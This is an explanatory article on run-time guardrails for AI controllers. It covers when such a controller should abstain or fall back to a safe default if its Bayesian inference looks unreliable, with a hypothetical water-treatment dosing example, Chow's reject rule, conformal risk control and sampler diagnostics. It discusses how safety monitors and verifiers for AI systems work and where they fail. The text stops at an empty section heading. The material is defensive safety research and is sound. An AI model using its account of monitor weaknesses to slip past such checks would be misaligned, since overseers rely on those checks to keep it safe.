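# Abstaining or Falling Back to a Safe Default When Posterior Inference Looks Unreliable

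## What does it mean for an AI system to fall back when its inference is unreliable?

In several proposals for safe AI, separate software checks each action before the AI system takes it. The software estimates how likely the action is to cause harm and blocks it if the estimate exceeds a set limit. Such a run-time rule is called a guardrail. The estimate comes from Bayesian inference, which uses data to work out how probable different explanations are. On realistic problems, computers can only approximate this inference, usually with no certified limit on the error.

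A designer may therefore add a second rule for when the inference itself looks untrustworthy. The system then abstains, meaning it does not act on the result, and does something else, called its fallback. A trigger is the run-time test that causes this when it fails.

### The posterior, at a water plant

In a hypothetical case, an AI controller sets the disinfectant dose at a water treatment plant. A sensor shows the disinfectant level dropping, and the controller proposes a higher dose. Perhaps demand is rising and the plant needs more disinfectant. Or perhaps the sensor is faulty, the level never dropped, and the higher dose would harm the people who drink the water.

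Bayesian inference starts from a prior, the probability of each explanation before the data come in. Say that in a given hour demand rises with probability 10% and the sensor develops this fault with probability 0.1%, while the remaining hours are ordinary. Each explanation also has a likelihood, the probability that it would produce the observed data. Suppose rising demand produces so low a reading 49% of the time, a faulty sensor always does, and an ordinary hour never does. Multiplying prior by likelihood gives 0.049 for demand and 0.001 for the sensor. Rescaled to add up to one, these become 98% and 2%, and that pair of numbers is the posterior. In symbols, with τ for an explanation and D for the data:

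P(τ | D) ∝ P(τ) × P(D | τ)

If the higher dose does harm whenever the sensor is faulty and never otherwise, the probability of harm is 2%, which is 200 times the plant's limit of 1 in 10,000. The guardrail therefore blocks the higher dose, and the plant stays at the last verified dose. Holding that dose is a safe default, a fallback that engineers fixed or verified in advance so that the plant can use it without new inference.

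A system can use the same posterior more or less cautiously. In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) compare the posterior to a committee of wise people who hold different theories, one of which is correct. Averaging their predictions, weighted by plausibility, gives the 2%. But the correct member may be in the minority, so the paper develops a more cautious rule. The rule selects the theory with the largest product of plausibility and predicted harm, and uses that theory's harm prediction as the bound. At the plant, it selects the faulty-sensor theory (0.02 × 1 against 0.98 × 0) and returns a bound of 100%. Bengio and colleagues prove that, with enough independent observations from a fixed source, the true probability of harm does not exceed such a bound, as long as the true theory had some weight in the prior.

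### World model, specification, verifier

Computing the plant's posterior takes a few lines of arithmetic because there are only three possible explanations. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) describes what such a check would need in general. It would need a world model, which is a mathematical description of how the AI system's outputs affect the world, and a safety specification, which defines mathematically which effects are acceptable. The plant's specification is that the probability of harm must be below 1 in 10,000. A verifier then produces a quantitative guarantee that the system meets the specification, relative to the world model. The guarantee can be anything from a formal proof to an estimate that converges on the right answer as computation grows.

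One promising form for the world model is a probabilistic program, which is ordinary code that also makes random choices. Each run of a water-plant program would randomly choose a level of demand and whether the sensor fails, then return a simulated reading. Inference works backward from the actual reading to the choices that probably led to it. Engineers can write such programs by hand, and Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that language models could write them for systems too complex to program by hand. But when a program makes thousands of random choices instead of two, there are too many possibilities to add up, so exact inference is typically infeasible.

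Approximate inference is any way of estimating a posterior that a computer cannot calculate exactly. Four kinds matter here. Markov chain Monte Carlo takes a random walk through the explanations, with steps designed so that in the long run it visits each one in proportion to its posterior probability. Importance sampling draws explanations from a simpler distribution and weights each draw to correct for the difference. Variational inference searches a family of simple distributions for the member closest to the posterior, which makes inference an optimisation problem. Amortised inference trains a neural network, often on simulated cases, to output an approximate posterior for new data almost at once, so most of the computing happens in advance.

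Many of these methods converge on the true posterior if they run for long enough, but that is little help to a plant that must set a dose within the minute. Even 100 independent draws from the exact posterior would have a 13% chance of including none in which the sensor is faulty, and the harm estimate would then be zero. Real samplers often do worse, because their draws can be correlated and may come from the wrong distribution.

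This gap shows up in Dalrymple and colleagues' scale for verifiers, which runs from 0 (no quantitative guarantee) to 10 (a proof short enough for people to check). Probabilistic inference that converges only in the limit is at level 6. Level 8 requires a formula for how much a finite run has left uncovered, and level 9 requires a sound upper bound on the probability of failure. The group thinks strong guarantees need level 8 or above. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, a later defence of the framework, concedes that at the lower levels a single estimate may have missed a mode (a separate cluster of probable explanations, such as the faulty sensor), although more computation makes the estimate more trustworthy.

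### Why switching off may not be safe

In their 2024 framework, Dalrymple and colleagues recommend using a verifier, but also monitoring the system while it runs and disabling it if the world model shows signs of being inaccurate. They point out that disabling a safety-critical system may itself be dangerous, as it would be for the controller of a moving self-driving car. Such a system needs a trustworthy backup, suited to its domain, that can bring it to a safe state when the main controller goes offline. The water plant also needs one, since shutting off the disinfectant would send untreated water to the town.

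In their driving example, the backup has its own safety specification, narrower than the main system's, and a world model that makes weaker assumptions about the road. There can be several such layers of backup. They also propose approving an AI system only for a limited period. If verification for the next period fails, operations shut down or move to a safe mode, so the system falls back unless somebody can show that continuing is safe.

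*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* describes a table-tennis robot that Google DeepMind trained in a simulation, which represents the soft rubber of the bat with three extra springs. The approximation is good enough for the robot to beat most people, but it has no certified error bound. A monitor could compare real data with the simulation and switch to a backup controller when the two diverge.

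Both passages concern errors in the world model. Calculating incorrectly from a good world model is a separate failure, and data that agree with the model will not reveal it.

### What the 2026 designs provide

Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) funds the Safeguarded AI programme, which set out to show that powerful AI should reach the world only through verified "gatekeepers". By May 2026 the programme had moved away from that goal. Ammann explains in the revised thesis, *Safeguarded AI*, that timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely, and directs the funding towards tools for formal verification and the resilience of critical systems. For automated control, Ammann still includes a backup controller, alongside a main controller and a run-time monitor, with a certificate that covers the behaviour of all three together. Possible applications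 include water and wastewater operations.

LawZero, a nonprofit in Montreal, has a design closer to the guardrail at the water plant. Its "Scientist AI" is a predictor trained to approximate a Bayesian posterior over statements about the world, with no reward for the effects of its predictions. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) places a guardrail around this predictor. For each answer, the guardrail compares the log-odds of harm if the system releases the answer with the log-odds if it withholds it, where log-odds are log(p/(1 − p)) and p is the probability of harm. If releasing the answer raises the log-odds by a threshold α or more, the system outputs a "noprediction" symbol, which can trigger a safe fallback policy.

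Because the rule is relative, its result depends heavily on how safe the fallback is. At the water plant, the higher dose carries a 2% risk. If holding the old dose carries a risk of 1 in 100,000, the gap in log-odds is about 7.6. But if demand has risen and holding the old dose carries a 1% risk of under-treated water, the gap shrinks to 0.7, and the higher dose looks far more acceptable. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that their measure treats withholding as the conservative option and assumes nothing happens by default. They say the threshold needs separate analysis where abstaining has its own risks, and that a system that takes actions needs "a conservative default action or policy". They leave the safety of agents built on the predictor to later work.

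The treatment of inference error is also incomplete. Bengio and colleagues allow for it with a margin. If the estimate is within δ of the true posterior probability, the guardrail should require the estimate to be below the limit by at least δ. With the plant's limit, no estimate can pass once δ reaches 1 in 10,000, so the controller always abstains. Nobody can set the margin without knowing δ, and the paper leaves an explicit estimator of the error, which would let the threshold adapt, to future engineering work. Its central safety theorem covers predictors that underestimate harm in a coordinated way. It excludes mistakes caused by too little data or computing power, which a fallback rule for unreliable inference has to handle. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) limits its safety case in the same way.

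### Three reasons to abstain

Bengio and colleagues note that a posterior can be wrong because of too little data, a bad prior or a model that leaves out the truth, and that limited computing power can make the approximation to the posterior inaccurate. A controller deciding whether to act benefits from distinguishing three situations, because the remedy for one does little for the others.

Sometimes the posterior is sound but the action is still too risky. At the water plant, a correct calculation gives a 2% chance that the sensor is faulty. More computation wouldn't change that figure, but more data could. Suppose a technician tests the water by hand, with a test that confirms a low level 99% of the time if the drop is real and 1% of the time if the sensor is faulty. One confirmation raises the odds in favour of rising demand from 49:1 to 4,851:1. The chance of a faulty sensor is now about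 2 in 10,000, still twice the limit. A second, independent confirmation lowers it to about 2 in a million, and the plant can raise the dose. More data can also help when an estimate is too uncertain to use because the average harm looks acceptable but plausible explanations imply very different levels of harm. New observations can help distinguish between those explanations.

In other cases the computation has failed, so the software returns something other than the 2% that the model and data together imply. For example, a random walk may have started among the rising-demand explanations and never reached the faulty-sensor explanation, so the software outputs a risk of zero. This requires more computation or a slower, more reliable method, because further readings would go into the same broken calculation.

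The last possibility is that the model does not cover the case. Suppose the supplier has delivered the disinfectant at twice its usual strength, and the program has no variable for strength. Even an exact posterior over demand and sensor faults would not reveal this danger. A question about a situation to which the model or its training data gives no probability, or almost none, is an out-of-support query. More computation only makes the wrong answer more precise. More data can make matters worse. As Bengio and colleagues explain in the 2024 paper, when the true theory is missing from the set, the posterior concentrates on the available theories closest to it, so the program grows more confident in a false explanation. Fixing this requires a different model, and somebody has to notice the need for one. Zou (2026), in *What Today’s “World Models” Can and Cannot Tell Us About Safety*, argues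 that good prediction is not enough, because a deployed system must keep checking whether the conditions under which engineers validated it still hold.

Small errors in a model also add up. Dalrymple and colleagues calculate that if a world model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a plan proved safe for n steps within the model is safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. With one decision an hour and ε at 1 in 10,000, the guarantee for one week falls to 98.3%, even if the proof is correct.

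Of the three situations, only the too-risky action reliably sets off the guardrail. When the computation has failed or the model has a gap, the estimated probability of harm that the guardrail compares with the limit is itself faulty. It may be small enough to pass, or it may be far too large, so the plant abstains unnecessarily. Triggers for these failures therefore have to be based on something other than that estimate.

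### What the system can do instead

A controller that does not trust its inference still has to do something, and there are five broad options.

- It can escalate, repeating the inference with a slower and more reliable method before deciding whether to abstain.
- It can take a fixed action that engineers chose beforehand, such as holding the last verified dose.
- It can hand over to a backup controller, a simpler program that goes on adjusting the dose by rules that engineers have verified, as in the Simplex architecture from control engineering.
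- It can ask a person, for example the operator on duty; the literature often calls a trusted person or policy in this role a mentor.
- It can stop, by closing the dosing pump or shutting down the plant.

Escalation suits a failed computation, but it takes time and can't fix a gap in the model. A held dose is available immediately, but a dose that was right at noon may be wrong by evening. A backup controller can adjust to the change if its own sensors work. An operator may know about the delivery that the program has no variable for, but can help only by answering before the water leaves the plant. Stopping does little harm when the output is an answer to a question, but at the plant it is the option most likely to need its own backup.

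## When is it better to abstain than to act?

Abstaining is better than acting when it does less harm than the mistakes it prevents. In *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970), C. K. Chow turned this into an exact rule for software that sorts inputs, such as images, into classes. The rule requires a penalty for abstaining and a posterior over the possible classes.

### Chow's rule

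Suppose that a wrong answer costs 1, a right answer costs nothing and abstaining costs d. If the most probable answer has posterior probability p, giving it has an expected cost of 1 − p, the chance of being wrong. Abstaining costs d whatever the truth is. The system should therefore abstain when 1 − p is greater than d, which is the same as

p < 1 − d

If the penalty d for abstaining is 0.1, the system answers only when it is at least 90% sure. With two possible answers, the more probable one always has p of at least 1/2, so a system with d above 1/2 never abstains. *Binary Classification with Bounded Abstention Rate* (2019) notes the usual assumption that d lies between 0 and 1/2.

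The same calculation applies to the guardrail at the water plant. If harming the customers has a loss of 1 and holding the old dose for an hour has a loss of 1/10,000, Chow's rule blocks any dose whose probability of harm is above 1 in 10,000. Choosing a limit on the probability of harm therefore implies a judgment about how bad harm is compared with holding. The plant's limit makes sense if one harmful dose is about as bad as 10,000 hours of unnecessary holding.

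Chow's rule has recently reappeared in a proposal for grading language models. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) proposes tests in which a right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0 and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points, with t stated in the instructions. If a model has probability p of being right, answering earns p − (1 − p)t/(1 − t) points on average, which is positive exactly when p is above t. At t = 0.9, a wrong answer loses 9 points, so it scores 10 points less than a right answer. Abstaining scores 1 point less than a right answer, which is a tenth of that gap, so this is Chow's rule with d = 0.1.

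### Trading coverage for risk

Often nobody can name d. Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2021), in *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers*, point out that mistakes and abstentions may come in different physical units, and Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, invite the reader to imagine pricing the disengagement of an autopilot. The alternative is to work with two quantities that a designer can measure. Let g be 1 when the system acts and 0 when it abstains. Then

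coverage = E[g]

selective risk = E[loss × g] / E[g]

Coverage is the share of cases in which the system acts, and selective risk is the average loss among those cases. A stricter threshold for acting usually lowers both, and the risk-coverage curve plots one against the other. Geifman and El-Yaniv measured several points on this curve for a neural network that labels small photographs from the standard CIFAR-10 dataset. The network is right 93.5% of the time when it has to label every photograph.

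| Error the designer will accept | Error among accepted test images | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| 6% | 5.7% | 97.8% |
| 4% | 3.8% | 93.2% |
| 2% | 1.5% | 84.7% |
| 1% | 0.9% | 78.6% |

As the error falls, reducing it further by abstaining requires giving up more coverage. Reducing the error from 5.7% to 3.8% lowers coverage by less than 5 points, while the smaller reduction from 1.5% to 0.9% lowers it by 6 points.

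A designer can cap the selective risk and maximise coverage, or fix the coverage and minimise the selective risk. Franc and Prusa showed that capping the risk leads to the same optimal strategies as Chow's approach of assigning a loss to abstention, a result that *Learning to predict with a guaranteed error* summarises. Franc and colleagues later extended the proof to a fixed coverage. In every version, the system picks the answer with the lowest expected loss, acts if that loss is below some threshold and abstains if it is above. Cases exactly at the threshold may need a random choice. To see why a threshold is optimal, suppose a rule acts on a case with an expected loss of 5% and abstains on an equally common case with an expected loss of 3%. Swapping the two decisions lowers the selective risk without changing the coverage, so the best rule contains no such pair.

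The threshold on expected loss is usually higher than the target selective risk, because the target is an average over the accepted cases. If expected loss is spread evenly from 0 to 10% across cases, a designer who wants a selective risk of 2% can act on every case below 4%, which gives 40% coverage. This amounts to setting Chow's d to 0.04, and the riskiest accepted cases have twice the target risk. A guardrail that applies the limit to every action is stricter than one that applies it to the average.

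For a given coverage, which cases the system answers depends only on how it ranks them. Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, compare real systems with an ideal one that would reject all its wrong answers before any right one. With that ranking, a classifier with 90% accuracy could avoid all errors at 90% coverage and reach 90/95, or 94.7%, accuracy at 95% coverage. Real classifiers fall short because some cases are inherently ambiguous, the model is too weak, the ranking is poor or there is too little data. A shift in the data adds a further loss. They find that rescaling confidence scores, a common remedy, does little because it rarely changes the ranking. Rescaling can still help when the threshold is fixed in advance, as with Chow's 1 − d, because the decision then depends on the score's value.

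How badly a ranking can fail depends on the problem. *Learning to predict with a guaranteed error* describes two artificial tasks, each with five classes of points arranged around a circle. The classifier's top score was a reasonable guide to when it should abstain for round clusters, but failed completely for clusters stretched along the circle. An uncertainty score learned from examples still worked on the stretched clusters.

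### The rule depends on the posterior it is meant to check

Chow's rule is optimal if the posterior is correct. If d = 0.1 again and the system reports a probability of 0.95 when the correct value is 0.80, the expected loss calculated from the reported probability is 0.05 for acting and 0.10 for abstaining, so the system acts. The actual expected loss from acting is 0.20, twice the loss from abstaining.

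When the loss from abstaining, d, is small, underconfidence does far less harm than overconfidence. With d = 0.10, a system that reports 0.85 when the correct value is 0.97 abstains and loses 0.10, when acting would have had an expected loss of 0.03. In general, an unnecessary abstention adds at most d to the expected loss, whereas an unjustified action can add up to 1 − d.

Overconfidence is also common. Kotte (2026), in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, tested six open-weight language models on tasks such as answering factual questions and extracting names from text. Their average confidence was between 74% and 97%, while their error ranged from 3% to 80% depending on the task. They were most overconfident where they were most often wrong.

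This makes Chow's rule a circular response to bad inference because, like the guardrail, it relies on the output of that inference. As before, a safety margin doesn't help, because allowing for a possible error of 0.15 would make the system always abstain.

Fumera, Roli and Giacinto (2000), in *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability*, show that moving the threshold may not help either. In their example, two classes overlap, and in the overlap the classifier overestimates the probability of one and underestimates that of the other. A single threshold accepts doubtful cases of the first class and rejects sound cases of the second, and moving it reduces one error but increases the other. A higher threshold for the first class and a lower one for the second restore the ideal decisions.

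Fumera and colleagues tried a separate threshold for each class on optical and radar images of farmland near Feltwell in England, sorting pixels into five types of ground, such as potatoes, carrots and bare soil. Both a nearest-neighbour classifier and a neural network were more accurate with these thresholds than under Chow's rule at the same rejection rates, up to 20%. However, they chose the thresholds for both rules on the test pixels. Chow's single threshold is the special case in which all five are equal, so some gain was almost certain to appear. Tortorella (2007), in *An Empirical Comparison of Ideal and Empirical ROC-Based Reject Rules*, compared Chow's rule with one based on the classifier's ROC curve, which plots correct detections against false alarms, and also found Chow's rule inappropriate when the estimated posteriors were unreliable.

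Separate thresholds for each class can correct an error that depends on which class the system predicts, but not one that affects only particular cases, such as when a sampler happens to miss the faulty-sensor explanation in a given hour. They also don't handle inputs unlike anything in the training data. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) treats such inputs as a separate reason to abstain and calls this novelty rejection.

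### Guarantees that do not trust the posterior

One option is to use the posterior only as a score and set the threshold for acting by comparing that score with real outcomes. A bad posterior then mostly reduces coverage, the share of cases in which the system acts. Proofs that this works rest on assumptions about the data, which vary from proof to proof.

El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010), in *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification*, aim for zero error. Their learner keeps every hypothesis that fits all the labelled examples, and it acts only when all of them give the same answer. If the true rule is among them, a unanimous answer has to be right. For straight-line classifiers, this is easy to check. The learner adds the new case to the examples with each label in turn, and abstains if a line can separate the two classes both times.

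With a finite set of hypotheses, the share of inputs this strategy rejects shrinks at least as fast as 1/m, where m is the number of training examples. No other strategy that guarantees zero error can have higher coverage. With infinitely many hypotheses, coverage can fall to zero. El-Yaniv and Wiener construct a distribution on which any learner that guarantees zero error with linear classifiers must reject every input, though coverage is good on easier distributions, such as mixtures of Gaussians.

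The assumptions are that the labels contain no noise, that the true rule is in the set and that the examples come independently from one distribution. Only the coverage result depends on the last assumption. If unfamiliar cases start to arrive, the hypotheses disagree more often and the system abstains more, but a unanimous answer is still right as long as the true rule hasn't changed. If the true rule isn't in the set, as with the missing explanation of double-strength disinfectant at the water plant, the hypotheses can be unanimous and wrong. Wiener and El-Yaniv (2011), in *Agnostic Selective Classification*, drop the requirement of a perfect hypothesis. Wherever their strategy doesn't abstain, it gives the same answer as the best available hypothesis, including any mistakes. An exact version is hard to compute.

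Geifman and El-Yaniv allow some error and in return need no set of hypotheses at all. They start with a trained classifier, any confidence score and a batch of fresh labelled cases, then use a binary search to look for the lowest threshold that is safe. At each step they count the errors among the cases above the threshold and calculate the largest true error rate b that could plausibly have produced so few. If n accepted cases contain no errors, b solves

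(1 − b)ⁿ = δ

where δ is the chance of a misleading batch that the designer will tolerate. Since the search tries several thresholds, each one gets an equal share of δ. With δ at 0.001, Geifman and El-Yaniv could promise at most 2% error on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, while answering almost 60% of the time. (An answer there counts as right if the true label is among the network's top five guesses.)

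The same formula shows that such methods are far from meeting the water plant's limit. To certify a harm rate of 1 in 10,000 at δ = 0.001, the plant would need about 97,000 accepted decisions with no harmful doses. At one decision an hour, that would take eleven years, and someone would have to confirm after each decision that no harm occurred.

The guarantee also assumes that future cases come from the same distribution as the labelled batch. If the plant's sampler misses the faulty-sensor explanation in one hour out of 50, it will do so during the labelled period too, and the threshold will reflect the resulting errors. But the batch contains no errors from a failure that begins later. The guarantee also covers only the average over accepted cases, so it can hold even when a few posteriors are badly wrong.

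### Conformal abstention

Much of the recent work on abstention uses conformal methods. These methods set a threshold on held-out calibration data and assume only that the calibration cases and new cases are exchangeable, meaning every ordering of them is equally probable. Conformal risk control, the version closest to this problem, keeps the expected loss below a target α for any model and any score.

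Conformal risk control has turned out to be awkward to apply to abstention. *A Joint Finite-Sample Certificate for Adaptive Selective Conformal Risk Control* (2026) points out that the standard method certifies the expected loss over all cases. Selective risk divides by the share of accepted cases, which is itself random. According to *Selective Conformal Risk Control* (2025), selection also disturbs exchangeability, because the accepted cases are no longer a typical sample. The original proof also requires the loss to move in only one direction as the threshold changes. *Asymptotic Risk Calibration for Selective Question Answering* (2026) gives a setting where the loss can move both ways, because accepting one more answer lowers it if the answer is right and raises it if the answer is wrong.

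Bai and Jin (2026), in *Conformal Selective Prediction with General Risk Control*, get around several of these obstacles. For each new case with unknown loss L between 0 and 1, they build a number E that is never negative and for which the average of E × L is at most 1. The system acts when E is at least 1/α. Whenever it acts, αE is at least 1, so the loss it incurs is at most αE × L, and the average of that is at most α. In the simplest version the test comes down to

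(1 + total loss of the calibration cases that looked at least as safe) / (n + 1) ≤ α

where n is the number of calibration cases and the 1 stands for the worst that the new case could do. With α at 1 in 10,000, the left side cannot be small enough until n reaches 9,999, so before then the plant would always abstain.

This is far fewer than 97,000 cases, but the guarantee is weaker. The test limits the harm per case received, counting each abstention as zero harm. A system that acts in 1 case out of 100 and does harm in half of those scores 0.5%, which passes a 1% limit. Bai and Jin therefore offer a second procedure that limits the average harm per case acted on, for users who want only low-risk cases to go through. They also show that when some actions are worth more than others, the best ranking, given plenty of data, is by expected harm divided by expected benefit.

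No method can get below a certain amount of abstention, and Kotte gives the minimum. Let μ be the risk when the system always acts, and p the coverage. The accepted cases may have a risk of at most α, and the rejected ones can't have a risk above 1, so μ ≤ αp + (1 − p). Rearranging gives

abstention rate ≥ (μ − α) / (1 − α)

A model that errs on 24% of cases in a name-extraction task must abstain on at least 15.6% of them to reduce its error on the rest to 10%. On one set of factual questions, where the models were wrong 80% of the time, the minimum was 78%. These figures assume that the confidence score ranks every wrong answer below every correct one. In practice, strict targets were mostly unattainable. The best of the three statistical bounds certified 80 of 716 combinations of model, dataset, score and target.

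Kotte also tested failures of exchangeability by setting the threshold on one dataset and using it on another where the model's basic error was above the target. The risk exceeded the target in 14 of 16 such transfers. Continually adjusting the threshold in response to observed errors did no better there, though it helped a great deal when the data changed gradually. A stricter monitor correctly certified none of the 16, but it needs the right answer for every case, including those where the system abstained, and a water plant that keeps its old dose can't observe what the higher dose would have done.

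### The harm done by the fallback

Chow's rule assigns a fixed loss to each abstention, selective risk ignores rejected cases, and Bai and Jin's measures count them as harmless. These choices are reasonable when a rejected X-ray goes to a radiologist. But if another controller takes over when the system abstains, the loss from abstaining should include that controller's failures.

The nearest precedent is a line of work called learning to defer, in which a model passes some cases to a human expert. As Ruggieri and Pugnana (2025), in *Things Machine Learning Models Know That They Don’t Know*, set it out, the overall risk adds the machine's loss on the cases it keeps to the human's loss on the others, and the human's loss may include a charge for being asked even when the answer is right. With any fallback in the human's place, and r for the rejection rate, this becomes

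total risk = (1 − r) × harm when acting + r × harm of the fallback on rejected cases

Suppose a system rejects 5% of its proposed actions, an illustrative rate. The accepted actions cause harm 1 time in 10,000. The rejected actions would have caused harm 1 time in 100, and the fallback that replaces them causes harm 1 time in 500. The table shows the expected number of harms in 10,000 decisions, both for this fallback and for one that is ten times worse.

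| What happens to the doubtful 5% | From the other 95% | From the doubtful 5% | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| The system acts anyway | 0.95 | 5.00 | 5.95 |
| Fallback that harms 1 time in 500 | 0.95 | 1.00 | 1.95 |
| Fallback that harms 1 time in 50 | 0.95 | 10.00 | 10.95 |

With the better fallback, abstention removes two thirds of the harm, and the fallback causes about half of what remains. With the worse one, the system would be safer if it never abstained. But the selective risk is 1 in 10,000 with either fallback, so a designer who reports only that figure cannot tell which one is safer.

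More abstention would not help with the better fallback either. Suppose the system rejects another 5% of all actions, and by luck these include every remaining harmful one. They would have caused 0.95 harms in 10,000 decisions, but a fallback that fails 1 time in 500 causes 1.00 in their place. The total rises slightly, to 2.00, even though the selective risk drops to zero. From here on, only a better fallback or a more selective trigger can reduce the total. The trigger could be much more selective, since 99 out of 100 rejected actions would have done no harm. By Kotte's formula, a perfect ranking could bring the accepted actions to the same risk of 1 in 10,000 by rejecting about 0.05% of actions, a hundredth as many.

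The fallback's harm must be measured on the rejected cases. A fallback that normally does well may do much worse when the main system's inference breaks down, especially if both use the same faulty sensor.

*Conformal Policy Control* (Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues, 2026) starts from a policy that past experience has shown to be safe and an improved but untested policy. It estimates the new policy's risk from old data by weighting each recorded action by the ratio of the new policy's probability of choosing it to the safe policy's. It then caps this ratio, using the loosest cap that keeps the estimated risk, corrected for limited data, within the target. Loosening the cap moves the system gradually from the safe policy to the new one. The guarantee covers the risk of the blend the system actually runs, including its fallback to the safe policy. In an experiment on designing biological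 molecules, moderate caps improved the results because the system wasted fewer trials on designs that could not work.

The method works only if there is already a safe policy and actions keep having the same effects as before. It also can't approve an action that the safe policy never takes, because no finite cap on the ratio would allow it. For example, if a plant had always held its dose constant, there would be no data to support approving a higher one.

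If the fallback's harm varies from case to case, the system should abstain when acting would do more expected harm than the fallback in the same case. This comparison replaces the fixed penalty in Chow's rule. At the water plant, holding the old dose is safe if the sensor is faulty but risky if demand has risen, so estimating the fallback's harm requires the same posterior that the system has reason to doubt. The designer can avoid this problem only by choosing a fallback whose harm stays below a known bound whichever explanation is true.

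## Which run-time checks reveal that inference has failed?

Approximate inference produces by-products that software can test even when the right answer is unknown. Markov chain Monte Carlo produces several random walks, which should give similar results, and importance sampling produces a set of weights, which no single draw should dominate. A neural network produces very few such by-products, so its output is harder to check.

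### Markov chains

The standard check is to run several chains from different starting points and compare them. For any quantity of interest, let W be the average variance within a chain of N draws, and let B be N times the variance of the chains' means. Then

R-hat = √( ((N − 1)/N × W + B/N) / W )

R-hat is close to 1 when the chains have explored the same region and larger when they have settled in different places. Vehtari, Gelman and colleagues (2019), in *Rank-normalization, folding, and localization*, recommend a threshold of 1.01 and at least four chains, each split in half so that slow drift within a chain also raises R-hat. They found that R-hat could fall below the older threshold of 1.1 well before the chains had converged. Their version also replaces draws with ranks and repeats the calculation on distances from the median. This catches a chain that has the right average but explores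 too little of the tails, which the older version missed.

Successive draws in a chain resemble each other, so 4,000 draws may carry no more information than 200 independent ones. The effective sample size (ESS) corrects for this. With S draws in all, and ρₜ for the correlation between draws t steps apart,

ESS = S / (1 + 2(ρ₁ + ρ₂ + …))

The usual minimum effective sample size (ESS) is 400, or 50 for each of the eight half-chains, because R-hat is unreliable below that. When chains are stuck in separate modes, the ESS calculated from all of them together falls to roughly the number of those modes.

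The ESS also gives the Monte Carlo standard error, the random error from using a finite number of draws. For a probability p, it is √(p(1 − p)/ESS). At the water plant, with p at 2% and an ESS of 400, the error is 0.7 percentage points, which is small enough to show that the higher dose exceeds the limit. But 400 is far too low for checking a risk near the limit, because estimating a probability of 1 in 10,000 to within a tenth of its value takes about a million effective draws.

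Another check, for divergent transitions, applies only to Hamiltonian Monte Carlo. Bernstein (2019) explains in *Static Analysis for Probabilistic Programs* that this method proposes each step by simulating a particle that moves over a landscape shaped by the posterior. A transition is divergent when the simulated particle strays far from its true path, usually because the landscape curves too sharply for the step size. The usual rule is to accept no divergences. However, Säilynoja, Schmitt and colleagues (2025) note in *Posterior SBC* that divergence warnings have missed real failures and raised false alarms. Neither R-hat nor a divergence shows the direction or size of the error, so a trigger can use them to block an action but not to correct the estimate.

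These checks take little extra time, since most computers can run four chains in parallel. Passing them is weak evidence of convergence, though. *MCMC Can See Can't See* (2026) proves that no finite list of such checks can certify convergence, and *Convergence of Independence Metropolis-Hastings Algorithms in High Dimensions* (2026) proves that R-hat wrongly passes one class of samplers with high probability.

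### Importance sampling

Importance sampling draws each θ from a convenient distribution g and gives it a weight proportional to p(θ)/g(θ), where p is the posterior. If the water plant uses its prior as g, each weight is the likelihood. A typical run of 10,000 draws has about 1,000 with rising demand (weight 0.49), 10 with a faulty sensor (weight 1) and the rest with ordinary hours (weight 0). The faulty-sensor draws contribute 10 of the total weight of 500, which gives the correct posterior probability of 2%.

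The simplest check measures how unevenly the weight is spread. With w for the weights after rescaling them to add up to one,

ESS = 1 / Σw²

This equals the number of draws when all the weights are equal, and falls towards 1 as their variance grows and a single draw comes to dominate. In the plant's run it is about 1,000, which sounds ample. Yet the harm estimate rests on just ten draws. Vehtari, Gelman and Gabry (2015), in *Pareto Smoothed Importance Sampling*, point out that this ESS ignores which quantity the user wants to estimate. They also give an error formula that takes the quantity into account:

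standard error = √( Σ w² (h − μ)² )

Here h is 1 for a harmful draw and 0 for a harmless one, and μ is the estimated probability of harm. The result for the plant is 0.6 percentage points, compared with the 0.4 that an ESS of 1,000 would give.

With only 1,000 draws, there is a 37% chance that none has a faulty sensor. All the positive weights are then equal, the ESS looks acceptable at about 100, and the harm estimate and its standard error are both exactly zero.

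The Pareto k-hat diagnostic checks for a related danger, that a rare draw with an enormous weight has not turned up yet. The software fits a generalised Pareto distribution, a standard model of extreme values, to the largest weights. For S draws, it uses the top S/5 or 3√S, whichever is smaller. K-hat estimates the distribution's shape parameter, k, which measures how heavy the tail is. The weights have a finite variance only if k is below 1/2, and a finite mean only if it is below 1.

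The usual limit for k-hat is 0.7. Between 0.5 and 0.7, the estimates are still usable if the software replaces the largest weights with smoother values from the fitted distribution. As k rises, additional draws improve accuracy more slowly. With S independent draws from the posterior, the squared error falls in proportion to 1/S, but at k = 0.7 Vehtari and colleagues found that it falls roughly as 1/S^0.6. Reducing the squared error to a tenth then takes about 46 times as many draws instead of 10 times.

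With few draws, the limit has to be stricter. *Approximating Bayesian leave-one-group-out cross-validation* (2026) gives it as

k-hat < min(1 − 1/log₁₀ S, 0.7)

which is 0.5 for 100 draws, 0.67 for 1,000 and 0.7 above about 2,200. Vehtari and colleagues also suggest a version of k-hat for the quantity of interest, which multiplies each weight by √(1 + h²) when h can be zero. For a yes-or-no harm this factor is never more than √2, so it hardly changes the result, and the error formula is more useful to a guardrail.

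Sequential Monte Carlo repeats importance sampling as new readings arrive. It reweights a population of draws after each reading and, when the ESS falls below some share of the population (often half), copies the heavily weighted draws and discards the light ones. This makes the weights equal again, so the ESS returns to its maximum even if most of the draws are copies of a few ancestors. If the plant's program discards its last faulty-sensor draw at ten o'clock, it cannot recover that explanation at eleven, when another reading might favour it, unless it allows the sensor to fail in any hour. A trigger should therefore use the ESS from just before each round of copying and also count the distinct ancestors that remain.

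### Neural networks and variational inference

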